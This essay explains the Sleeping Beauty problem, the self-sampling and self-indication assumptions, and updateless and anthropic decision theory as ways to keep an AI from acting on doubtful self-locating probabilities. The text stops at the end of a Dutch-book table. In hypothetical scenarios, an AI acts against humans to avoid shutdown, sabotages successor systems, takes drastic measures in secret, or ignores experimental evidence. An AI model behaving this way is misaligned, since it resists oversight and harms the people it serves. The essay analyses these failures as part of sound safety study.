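# Can updateless or anthropic decision theory protect an AI from anthropic probability errors?

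## How could a wrong anthropic principle lead an AI into a drastic mistake?

Anthropic reasoning is the practice of drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists or observes something. For example, anyone who is alive can safely infer that her planet supports life. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's existence also tells her anything about how many other people there are, or how long her species will last. An anthropic principle is a rule for assigning probabilities to the answers to such questions. Philosophers have proposed several, and the two best known contradict each other.

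Anthropic reasoning is mostly a theoretical puzzle for humans, but an AI could need it in ordinary work. Developers can run one program as thousands of identical copies, or restart it with no memory of earlier runs, and an AI may know that it is near the beginning of a fast-growing series of systems. To reason about these situations, it needs a self-locating probability, which is the probability an agent gives to being a particular observer, copy or moment among several that it cannot tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares the problem to having a complete and correct map of the world without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. In an example by the philosopher John Perry, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library can study a detailed account of the building, and even a biography of himself, without learning who or where he is.

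### The Sleeping Beauty problem

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same, and Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

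Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, gave a quick argument for each of two answers. The argument for 1/2 is that the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake, so waking gives her no reason to change her mind. The argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads, and she has no grounds for thinking this waking is special.

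Elga defended 1/3 with an argument that does not rely on repeating the experiment. Beauty could be in one of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations must be equally probable. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever the result, so they could just as well toss the coin that night. She would then be predicting a fair toss that had not happened yet, so she should give heads 1/2. This makes Monday after heads as probable as Monday after tails. All three situations are therefore equally probable, and each gets 1/3.

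David Lewis replied in 2001 in defense of 1/2, holding that Beauty learns nothing relevant by waking. The dispute is still open. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues against Lewis that Beauty does learn something, because her being awake is a non-trivial fact during the two days of the experiment. Elga had agreed with Lewis that she receives no new information, but claimed that her probability should change anyway because her place in time has become relevant to the coin. So people who agree on 1/3 still disagree about why. Part of the trouble is that the usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence makes a proposition certain and then keeps it certain, which doesn't work for a belief like "it is not yet noon". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the rule needs amending for self-locating beliefs, and describes several rival amendments.

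### Two assumptions behind the two answers

Each answer follows from a general principle. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), an observer keeps the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and, within each world, reasons as if she had been picked at random from the observers who actually exist there. Only observers in her reference class count, meaning the set of observers among whom she includes herself. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she had been picked at random from all the observers she might be, across all the possible worlds. This makes worlds with more such observers more probable.

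*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) applies both SSA and SIA to the Sleeping Beauty problem. With Beauty's own possible wakings as the reference class, SSA gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, then splits the 1/2 for tails evenly between the two days. SIA gives each of the three possible wakings a probability of 1/3. The last column of the table follows from the others by conditional probability.

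| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails | Heads on waking | Heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

That 2/3 is awkward for SSA because, if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty must believe that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. SIA avoids this, but it makes Beauty more confident of tails merely because she woke up.

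SSA has a second weakness, which matters a good deal for AI, because its answer depends on who is in the reference class. If the class also includes N people outside the experiment, Beauty's chance of finding herself among the experimental wakings is 1/(N+1) under heads and 2/(N+2) under tails, so the probability of heads is (N+2)/(3N+4). That is 1/2 with no outsiders, 3/7 with one, and almost exactly 1/3 with a million. Armstrong calls the effect puzzling, since the bounds of the class can look arbitrary, and SSA has no rule for setting them.

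### Why no experiment settles it

Repeating the Sleeping Beauty experiment can't settle whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3, because the people scoring her have to decide what counts as one trial. Suppose researchers run it a thousand times and get heads in five hundred runs. Beauty wakes 1,500 times, five hundred of them after heads. If she says "heads" at every waking, she is right in a third of her wakings and in half of the runs, so a score per waking favours 1/3 and a score per run favours 1/2. Armstrong points out that the appeal to good calibration fails in the same way. Someone who assigns a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but that could mean half of her estimates or half of the experiments.

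A bet reveals a probability only together with an assumption about how the bettor chooses, so bringing in money helps less than it seems to. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) lets Beauty stake a fraction of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes, to make her wealth grow as fast as possible over many repetitions. The best stake is one third of her wealth. She gets that figure whether she plans per experiment with a probability of 1/2 for heads, counting the tails bet twice, or per waking with a probability of 1/3. Abramowitz nonetheless counts the result in favour of 1/3, because a Beauty who uses 1/2 and judges each waking's bet on its own can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money however the coin lands. But that loss comes from judging the bets one at a time. If she keeps her 1/2 and counts the tails bet twice, she accepts exactly the same bets as a believer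 in 1/3, and both avoid the guaranteed loss.

*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) attributes the long disagreement partly to the fact that every known approach leads to paradoxical conclusions. This puts an AI's designer in an uncomfortable position. The system cannot learn the right principle from experience, because the two camps agree on everything an outside observer could record.

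### From a probability to an action

A self-locating probability can do harm only when something acts on it, and choosing an action also requires a decision theory. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) gives the rule as picking acts that causally promote good outcomes, even when those acts are signs of bad outcomes they do not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what one should expect given that one performs it.

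CDT and EDT differ greatly once an agent has copies. A CDT agent leaves its copy out of the calculation because its own choice does not cause the copy's choice. An EDT agent counts both results because, if it accepts an offer, its copy is almost certainly accepting the same offer. According to Armstrong, an EDT agent using SSA generally makes the same decisions as a CDT agent using SIA. An outside observer could therefore see everything such an agent did and still not know which anthropic principle it held.

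Theories that try to do without such a principle use two further terms, "prior" and "policy". The prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to whole worlds before considering that it exists or has observed anything. In Beauty's case, both camps agree that the prior is 1/2 for the heads world and 1/2 for the tails world. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "stake a third of your wealth on tails whenever you wake".

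### What an AI might do under SSA

Consider an AI that accepts SSA and takes all AIs as its reference class. Its records show that it is roughly the five-billionth AI instance ever to run. It compares two hypotheses: the series ends at ten billion instances, or it continues to ten trillion. The ordinary evidence about wars, laws and markets gives the early end a probability of 1%. (All these figures are invented, to show the mechanism.)

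Under SSA the AI asks how likely it was to find itself at that exact place in the series. The chance is one in ten billion on the first hypothesis and one in ten trillion on the second. The AI therefore multiplies its odds of an early end by 1,000, from 1:99 to 1000:99, which is a probability of about 91%. It makes this update based only on its place in the series, without having seen any new threat.

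This is the Doomsday argument, which philosophers usually apply to humans, applied to AIs. In a popular shortcut, an observer has only a 5% chance of being among the first 5% of all observers, so it can be 95% confident that the final total is less than twenty times the number so far. The shortcut works only if the observer starts with no firm view about the total. Fast growth makes the conclusion alarming. If the cumulative number of AIs doubles every year, it grows twentyfold in a little over four years, so an AI using the shortcut would be 95% confident that this growth will stop before then.

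The AI's response depends on its goals. If it wants to preserve itself, it may conclude that humans are about to shut AIs down, and act against them first. It may also notice that SSA implies only that the final number of AIs will be low, not why. A halt to the production of new AIs would keep the number low just as well as a catastrophe, and the AI could survive a halt. So it has a motive to sabotage its successors or the people who build them. An AI with a harmless goal, such as running a power grid efficiently, could have the same motives, since a sudden end to all AIs would also end its work on the grid.

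Even an AI that wants to help people could make a drastic mistake. Suppose it counts humans and AIs together. As AI instances come to outnumber all the humans who have ever lived, the argument predicts that both will soon end. The AI might press for lockdowns, hunt for pathogens that do not exist, suspect other systems of treachery, or try to stop technical progress. It might do these things in secret, because people who count only humans would not share its alarm. Reducing the ordinary risk would not calm it much. If it cut that risk tenfold in the example above, from 1% to 0.1%, the factor of a thousand would still apply, and SSA would give a probability of almost exactly one half. The AI would still see grave danger after every precaution, so it would have an obvious reason to take stronger ones.

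A natural objection is that no random draw produced an AI that knows its own serial number. A defender of SSA will answer that SSA never assumed a literal lottery, and that "as if at random" is a rule for assigning probabilities when one has no better reason to expect one position than another. It is hard to see what observation would change either side's mind, and the same difficulty arises with Beauty's coin.

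A properly functioning AI could also reason this way. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) uses a modified SSA to argue that superintelligent AI is less likely to come into existence than one would otherwise think. The modification weights each observer by the size of its mind. Without this weighting, humans would be an atypical sample, because animals greatly outnumber them. The paper is serious work, and it shows how much adjusting the sampling rule can change a conclusion about the future. An AI that has learned from human writing may well have encountered such arguments, and it could find them convincing even if they are wrong.

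### What an AI might do under SIA

An AI that uses SIA has no such cause for alarm. It knows its place in the series, and both hypotheses include one observer in that place, so the odds stay at 1:99. SIA causes a different problem by favouring worlds with more observers.

Suppose an AI compares the hypothesis that the universe contains a trillion observers who cannot tell themselves apart from it with the hypothesis that it is the only one. It initially gives the first hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance. SIA multiplies the odds by a trillion, leaving the AI with only about a one-in-a-million chance that the first hypothesis is false. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this kind of reasoning with the Presumptuous Philosopher, who tells physicists not to bother with an experiment because his own existence has already shown that the larger of two possible universes is real. In Armstrong's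 version, the philosopher will bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and keep betting as the experimental evidence mounts against him. An AI that directs a research programme or a budget could disregard experimental evidence for the same reason, and it could come to believe that it almost certainly lives in a simulation.

In a more exotic scenario, an AI becomes nearly certain that bacteria are conscious. Most people think this wildly improbable. Suppose the probability is one in 10^20, but that if bacteria are conscious, the world contains 10^25 times as many observers. An AI that favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers would end with odds of 100,000 to 1 that bacteria are conscious. If it also cared about the welfare of all conscious beings, it might try to make the planet comfortable for bacteria and treat humans as a minor consideration or an obstacle. The same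 could happen with insects or simple computer programs.

This scenario is weaker than it looks because it relies on an incomplete version of SIA. *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* quotes Bostrom's version, which favours hypotheses on which "many observers exist" without restricting who they are. Armstrong combines this with SSA and treats the agent as drawn only from observers it might actually be. An AI knows that it is not a bacterium. Conscious bacteria would raise the number of observers by a factor of 10^25, but they would lower the AI's chance of being the one observer that is this AI by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Armstrong notes the same cancellation for the Presumptuous Philosopher, who has no reason to favour a larger universe if each universe holds only one such philosopher. Applying SIA carefully would therefore prevent the bacterial paradise, but it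 would not prevent the AI's other error, becoming certain that crowds of its own duplicates exist, because that conclusion follows from SIA correctly applied.

An AI might hedge by dividing its confidence between SSA and SIA. In the example with ten billion instances, an AI with 20% confidence in SSA and 80% in SIA would still assign a probability of about 19% to the series ending early, when the evidence supports 1%. Hedging reduces the error without removing it, and also makes the AI favor worlds with more observers, as SIA does.

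These scenarios come from working out what the definitions imply, and nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely they are. For the SSA disaster to happen, an AI would have to accept the principle, choose a reference class that makes the end look near, have goals that the end would threaten, decide to act, and get past whatever people do to stop it. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, the probability of the disaster is about 3%. If each has a 10% chance, it is one in 100,000. Any such estimate is a product of illustrative guesses and is no more reliable than they are. The case for taking the scenarios seriously rests more on the size of the possible harm, and on the fact that an otherwise competent and well-meaning AI could reason this way.

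### Acting without a self-locating probability

One response would be to find the correct anthropic principle and build it into the AI. That seems unlikely to work, since philosophers have argued about the Sleeping Beauty problem for a quarter of a century without agreeing on an answer. The alternative is to build the AI so that its actions never depend on a self-locating probability, in which case it would not matter which principle was correct, or whether any was.

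The idea has two main sources. The first is Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong that asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm and work out what to output. The algorithm has preferences about how a collection of programs should run, each of which might be the universe it inhabits. Given an input, it looks for every point where those programs call it with that input, and picks the output with the best overall result. It does no explicit Bayesian updating. The theory was later named updateless decision theory (UDT), and under that name it tells an agent to follow the policy that is best according to its prior. A later post, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, sums up the consequence for Beauty as "You're all your copies at once." Until she learns what day it is, she can act as though there were no fact about whether it is Monday or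 Tuesday.

The second source is Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), set out in 2011 and revised in 2017. Armstrong does not choose between SSA and SIA, and argues that probability is the wrong tool for situations with copies and amnesia. ADT starts from things that supporters of both already accept: the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, what the agent values, and the fact that identical copies decide alike. He claims that this removes the Doomsday argument's apparent reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities warrant. The AI in the example above would use its original 1% in the calculation instead of the 91%.

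## How can an AI choose without deciding which observer it is?

UDT and ADT have an agent compare whole policies, which assign an action to each possible observation. Two copies that cannot tell themselves apart make the same observation, so any policy assigns them the same action. The agent can therefore add up the results for both copies without knowing which one it is. An agent that relies on self-locating probabilities instead estimates which observer it is, then compares the actions open to that observer.

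### UDT as a procedure

An AI that follows UDT works through five steps.

1. It lists the possible worlds and gives each one its weight from the prior.
2. In each world, it finds every place where its own decision procedure runs, and notes what the procedure observes there.
3. For each policy, it works out how each world would go if the procedure followed that policy in all of those places.
4. It multiplies the value of each result by the weight of the world, and adds up the products.
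5. It picks the policy with the highest sum, then takes the action which that policy assigns to its present observation.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a short formula:

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

Here π is a policy, w is a possible world, and P(w) is that world's prior probability. U(w, π) is how much the AI values the world's whole history when its procedure follows π. The sign Σ means that the AI multiplies P(w) by U(w, π) for each world and adds the results. The policy with the highest V is ex ante optimal, meaning best in expectation when judged from the prior. The formula has no term for the probability of being one copy or another.

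McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the theory more generally:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

In this version the worlds are Dai's computer programs, and f is the policy. E is a list of execution histories, one for each program, recording everything the program does. M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run exactly as E describes if the AI implemented f. U(E) is the value of the whole list, and the sum runs over all possible lists. Dai calls M the AI's "mathematical intuition" and does not specify how it works.

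This general formula has no separate prior. As Dai explains in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, if the AI values what happens in each program independently of the others, its preferences split into a probability for each program and a utility function for each program's history. That special case gives the shorter formula, with U(w, π) as an average over the histories that world w might have. So in UDT, the distinction between how probable a world is and how much the AI cares about it partly depends on how we choose to write down the AI's preferences.

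The AI has to compare complete policies, which it did not do in Dai's first version of updateless decision theory. In that version, which McAllister labels UDT1, the AI looks only for the best output for the observation it has received. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a case where UDT1 can go wrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows the AI the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The AI gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way.

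An AI that works out its answer for heads alone has to guess what it would have said after tails. If it thinks that answer is more than two-thirds likely to be "$10", then "$10" looks better after heads too, and it can end up taking the smaller sum. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, avoids the guess by comparing all four policies and choosing the best one, which is to say "$20" whatever the coin shows.

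Observations still matter under UDT, because a policy can assign different actions to different observations. Suppose the AI never receives a particular observation in some world, and nothing there depends on how it would respond to that observation. The choice of response then doesn't change that world's contribution to expected utility, so the AI can ignore that world when choosing the response. Dai points out that the AI doesn't need to set the world's probability to zero and rescale the rest.

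### Working out the price of a coupon

Armstrong turns Sleeping Beauty into a decision problem by offering her a coupon every time she wakes. The coupon costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She values money in proportion to the amount. In the simplest case she has total values, meaning she cares about the sum of what all her wakings receive.

When she wakes, she has only one possible observation, so there are only two policies to compare. If the coin lands tails, she wakes twice, and the policy applies both times.

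| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −x | 2(1 − x) | ½·2(1 − x) − ½·x = 1 − 3x/2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buying is better whenever 1 − 3x/2 is above zero, so Beauty buys at any price below £2/3, or about 67p. At 60p, for example, she loses 60p if the coin landed heads and gains 40p twice if it landed tails, for an average gain of 10p. Tossing a coin of her own to decide would not help, because buying with probability q is worth q(1 − 3x/2), which is highest at q = 1 when the price is below £2/3 and at q = 0 when it is above.

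The only probability in this calculation is the 1/2 for each side of a fair coin, which both camps in the Sleeping Beauty dispute accept. The second tails waking appears as a second payment. Beauty pays 65p for a £1 coupon when she wakes, but she would have paid at most 50p for a single coupon on Sunday, with the same opinion of the coin. Paying 65p therefore doesn't show that she thinks tails is about 2/3 likely.

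The price Beauty will pay also changes correctly when she learns something. If the researchers tell her the day each time she wakes, she has two possible observations, and her policy must specify what to do after each. She hears "Monday" once in each world, so buying on Monday is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she pays up to 50p. She hears "Tuesday" only in the tails world, so buying on Tuesday is worth ½(1 − x), and she pays up to £1. On Tuesday she acts exactly as someone certain of tails would, although her calculation still gives the heads world a weight of 1/2.

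The AI in the Doomsday example can use the same method, with its original 1% probability that the series will end early. Suppose it is considering a precaution that costs C in either case and prevents a loss of B if the series is about to end. Each world contains one instance with its serial number, so the policy "take the precaution on seeing this number" is worth 0.01B − C, and the AI takes the precaution only if B is more than 100 times C. With the 91% probability it got from SSA, it would have taken the precaution if B was more than about 1.1 times C.

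Large numbers of copies can still produce extreme behaviour. If tails leads to n wakings instead of two, buying a coupon for x pounds is worth ½·n(1 − x) − ½·x, so Beauty will pay up to n/(n + 1) pounds. With a million wakings, she will pay more than 99.99p for a coupon on a fair coin. This is reasonable if she has total values, because tails would make her win a million times. UDT therefore does not ensure that an AI will be indifferent to the number of its copies.

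### Why one choice counts for every copy

The coupon calculation assumes that when Beauty considers buying, she should suppose that she buys at both wakings if the coin lands tails. A supporter of CDT will object that her choice on Monday does not cause her choice on Tuesday. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats UDT as a combination of this assumption and the idea of choosing by policy.

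They explain the assumption with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical, deterministic programs. Each program must cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent treats its opponent's action as fixed and assigns some probability p to cooperation. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

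A UDT agent instead supposes that its decision procedure outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and compares the results. Since the same procedure runs in both players, they either both cooperate, for an outcome of 2, or both defect, for an outcome of 1. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it has no concern for the other player. It never considers the case where one program cooperates and its exact duplicate defects, because that case is impossible.

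Many decision theorists still think defection is rational here, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge. These theorists argue that the agent would do better by defecting, whatever the copy does. The disagreement is about what an agent should imagine when it considers acting differently. A CDT agent imagines changing one physical event and its effects, with everything else held fixed. A UDT agent imagines a different output from an abstract procedure, and so a change everywhere that procedure runs. For someone designing a program that will face its own copies, the UDT answer seems clearly better, since the designer chooses one program for both players. Each copy gets 2 if that program cooperates and 1 if it defects.

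It is harder to say how an AI would find all the places where its procedure runs. The problem description in Sleeping Beauty lists them, but in the real world, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, a copy might use another programming language, or someone might have disguised its code. An opponent might also be a partial copy that does what the AI does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The AI's choice should then carry some weight in predicting the opponent's, but less than it would for a duplicate.

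An agent can use mathematical proof to avoid having to search for its copies. In what Soares and Fallenstein call proof-based UDT, the agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it goes through the policies and looks for a proof that the outcome follows if its procedure selects that policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. The proof must account for every copy, however well hidden, so the agent needs no separate method for locating them.

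This defines the best policy but is not a program anyone could run, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists. It also deals badly with chance, since an agent in an uncertain world can rarely prove that a definite outcome will follow. And it can give absurd answers about very simple agents. If a program always outputs "low", one can prove that it never outputs "medium". Since anything follows from a false premise, one can then also prove that "medium" would lead to the best possible outcome. Soares and Fallenstein report that this fault disappears when the procedure evaluates itself, but they conclude that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output.

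### Armstrong's three principles

Armstrong reaches the same price for the coupon without the UDT formula. He starts from what both camps accept and adds three principles, though not every agent needs all three. He lists them from what he considers the most intuitive to the least.

Under anthropic diachronic consistency, or consistency over time, an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future copy will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty knows who she is and what day it is, so she can do the calculation in the table above as ordinary planning. She concludes that she wants her later selves to buy below 67p. When she wakes, she remembers Sunday and has the same goals, so the plan still binds her.

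Without this principle, Beauty could make the plan and then abandon it. Suppose the price is 60p, and that on waking she gives heads a probability of 1/2 and counts only the coupon in front of her. She now expects to lose 10p and refuses, although on Sunday she expected the policy of buying to gain 10p. Armstrong argues for consistency because outsiders can exploit an agent whose preferences change predictably, by selling her something now that she will later pay more to reverse. He suggests several ways to make a commitment binding, such as leaving money in escrow or making a public promise. An agent with access to its own decision algorithm could also rewrite it, which is more realistic for an AI than for a person. To bind both later selves, Beauty must commit on Sunday, because on Monday she cannot bind her Tuesday self, who will remember nothing of Monday.

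In the standard version of the problem, consistency over time is enough to settle the choice for any agent whose copies all want the same thing. Armstrong's simplest example is a "non-indexical" agent, devoted to a single cause such as making paperclips, that does not care which copy collects the money. Agents with total or average values also qualify, although those with average values arrive at a different price.

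The principle of irrelevant outside details covers cases where nobody could have made a plan. In Bostrom's incubator version, there is no Beauty on Sunday. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads, and two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person is offered the coupon. AI instances are often in this position, since a server can start one or two copies of a stored program without any earlier instance having thought about it.

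Armstrong's principle is that if two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide alike in both, however the problems came about. We can apply it by imagining that an original Beauty existed and that the machine either copied her or left her alone. She would have planned for her copies to buy below 67p, and consistency over time would require them to follow that plan. The people in the incubator face the same choice with the same stakes, so they should buy below 67p too.

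He supports the principle with another amnesia story. Suppose Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday, and someone offers, for a fee, to restore her memories just long enough for her to decide about the coupon. Paying seems pointless, because nothing she could remember would bear on the decision. A sceptic could answer that this Beauty at least had a past, and that a plan nobody made can't bind anyone. The principle rules that answer out without really refuting it, but the sceptic has to accept that two people with the same evidence and stakes should act differently because of a history neither can detect. UDT reaches the incubator result without this extra step, because the worlds, weights and payments are the same as before and the calculation doesn't involve an earlier self.

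Irrelevant inside details is the least intuitive of the principles, and only selfish agents need it. Two identical copies can both think "I want the money for myself" and want different things, because "myself" refers to a different copy in each case. Consistency over time does not apply to these copies, since it excludes later selves with different preferences. Under the new principle, only the possible joint decisions and what each agent gets from them matter. If those match in two situations, and all the agents know it, they should decide alike in both. One can then look for an unselfish agent whose payoffs match the selfish agent's and use the same answer for both. A selfish agent in the incubator version needs all three principles, and the price it reaches depends on how it defines its own interests.

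Armstrong expects a causal decision theorist to object that this principle tacitly assumes EDT, because it counts only outcomes in which the copies decide alike. He replies that any agent, including a causal one, would want other agents and its own future copies to follow the principle, so selfish agents could treat it as a mutually beneficial deal. That gives a selfish agent good reason to want the principle generally adopted. It is less clear that a copy has reason to follow it if that copy is already awake, cares only about itself, and believes its choice doesn't affect the others.

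### Linkings and the definition of ADT

The three principles apply to agents who are identical and know it. To extend his approach to other agents, Armstrong needed a more general way to describe how decisions depend on each other. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. For example, "both will decide alike" and "they will decide differently" are linkings.

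Armstrong calls a linking self-confirming if, whenever both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if both programs believe that they will decide alike, each expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate and the belief comes true. If both believe that they will decide differently, each expects 0 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so both defect, which makes the belief false.

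The same test applies to the coupon. Suppose Beauty believes that her two tails wakings will decide differently. Then exactly one coupon gets bought after tails whatever she does, and buying only adds a possible loss after heads. She therefore refuses at both wakings, which contradicts her belief. If she instead believes that her wakings will decide alike, she buys at both whenever the coupon costs less than 67p, as she expected.

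The requirement prevents wishful thinking, but it does not always pick out a single linking. Armstrong notes that CDT can itself be described as accepting a self-confirming linking, roughly that the other agent will maximise its utility as if the two decisions were independent. In many situations, another linking would leave every agent better off.

He therefore defines an ADT agent as one that would adopt a self-confirming linking with any other agent willing to do the same. Adopting a linking means accepting it as a premise when reasoning about what to do. Given that premise, the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, using the ordinary, non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds. In the coupon problem, Beauty accepts that her wakings decide alike, gives each side of the coin 1/2, and gets 1 − 3x/2 as before.

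The condition that the other agent must be equally willing stops CDT agents from exploiting an ADT agent, since they would otherwise accept its cooperation and give nothing back. To show why one might want to be an ADT agent, Armstrong imagines a magical brand that compels anyone who wears it to cooperate with all other wearers. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would decline the brand, but if several agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want them all to wear it. Real agents can get the same effect by committing themselves in advance. A developer who launches many copies of one AI is in much the same position as the ancestor, and can build in the commitment before any copy has to choose.

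ADT also covers some cases where the anthropic principles give no answer. Armstrong points out that SSA and SIA both fail when there are infinitely many observers, and that SIA fails even when only the expected number is infinite. ADT still works if the agent has bounded utilities or finitely many options. Bounded utilities are the more reassuring condition, because an agent that adds up benefits without limit can face two infinitely good options with no obvious way to choose between them.

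### How ADT relates to UDT and functional decision theory

Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of two more general theories, UDT and functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) hold in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should think of its decision as the result of a fixed mathematical function that works out which of its possible outputs would lead to the best outcome.

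They claim that this rule earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, for example. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box and leave a smaller, visible sum behind. The predictor has in effect already computed the agent's function, so an FDT agent treats the prediction much as Beauty treats her other waking, and takes only the closed box.

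UDT and FDT therefore take into account predictions and simulations as well as copies, because all of these can depend on the agent's procedure. ADT is narrower, because its linkings hold only between agents who are making decisions. It also starts from agents who may be selfish, whereas UDT's utility function applies to the histories of whole worlds, in which nothing is marked as "me".

UDT and FDT differ mainly over how an agent should work out what would follow from its choice. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai stayed close to EDT. An EDT agent calculates expected utility given its action and its observations, and UDT1 drops the observations. FDT is closer to CDT and uses causal diagrams, extended to include the logical effects of a function's output. The entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse that part of FDT. The difference doesn't affect the coupon decision,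 where everyone agrees that identical wakings decide alike. It could matter when the agent has to work out for itself which other processes depend on its choice.

Armstrong thinks the three principles, applied to identical copies, have a strong claim to be normative, meaning that they describe how such agents ought to decide. For ADT in general, he makes only the practical claim that agents who follow it can obtain gains they would otherwise miss. Identical copies with the same policy cannot expect to gain at each other's expense, so they have nothing to bargain over. Agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the benefits of cooperating, and Armstrong says ADT is incomplete without an agreed method for doing so.

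## Would an AI that keeps self-locating probabilities act any worse?

Beauty worked out a top price of about 67p for her coupon without considering what day it was. She could instead assign a probability to tails each time she wakes and use it to decide. Whether she loses money by doing so depends on which anthropic principle she combines with which decision theory.

### Four prices for one coupon

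As before, Beauty has total values. The coupon costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. When she wakes, SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2 and SIA gives it 2/3. Under CDT she counts only the coupon in front of her. Under EDT she counts two coupons if the coin landed tails, because she expects to buy one at each waking.

| Combination | Value of buying, as Beauty calculates it on waking | Highest price she will pay |
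|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |
| CDT with SIA | ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x | £2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | ½·2(1 − x) − ½x | £2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | ⅔·2(1 − x) − ⅓x | £4/5 |

Two of the combinations match the plan she would have made on Sunday, when she would have expected to gain 1 − 3x/2 per experiment by buying at every waking. The other two depart from that plan. At 60p, a CDT agent with SSA refuses the coupon and misses an average gain of 10p per experiment. At 75p, an EDT agent with SIA buys it, expecting to gain about 8p, but loses an average of 12.5p.

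The philosopher R. A. Briggs set out these pairings in 2010. They work because the extra waking after tails should be counted once, and each pairing does this through either SIA, which makes tails more probable, or EDT, which doubles the payment. An agent would count the waking twice if it used both and not at all if it used neither.

Double-counting can cost an AI with many copies much more. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely, before considering its own existence, that it runs alone or as 1,000 identical copies. It can take a gamble that earns £1 per copy if there are 1,000 copies and loses £L if it runs alone. Under the prior probabilities, the gamble is worth taking if L is below 1,000. An AI that combines EDT with SIA considers the 1,000-copy case 1,000 times as probable and also counts all 1,000 winnings, so it will risk up to £1,000,000.

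EDT with SSA has its own fault when Beauty learns the day. If the researchers tell her it is Monday, the best plan is to pay up to 50p. But SSA then gives heads a probability of 2/3, so she will pay no more than 33p. At a price of 40p, she refuses a purchase that would gain her 10p per experiment on average.

She can avoid this by shrinking her reference class to observers who have exactly her present evidence. There is then one such observer on Monday in each world, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Philosophers call this double halving, because she answers 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. They call SIA's answer of 1/3 thirding. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies generalised versions of the two sound pairings, EDT with double halving and CDT with thirding, as alternatives to choosing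 the ex ante optimal policy.

### Bets that lose money however the coin lands

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee her a loss. Philosophers have used Dutch books to argue for both answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. The test is fair only if Beauty knows how the betting works, since anyone can exploit a person by hiding information from her. Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2004 that the bookmaker should sleep and wake with Beauty, so he never knows more than she does.

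Under those rules, each of the two bad combinations loses money on a different pair of bets. Hitchcock devised the bets against CDT with SSA, and Briggs devised those against EDT with SIA. The table leaves out the few cents added to each bet to make it attractive.

| Combination | Bet on Sunday | Bet at every waking | Total after heads | Total after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | Heads −$15, tails +$15 | Heads +$10, tails −$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
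| EDT with SIA | Heads +$15, tails −$15 | Heads −$20, tails +$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

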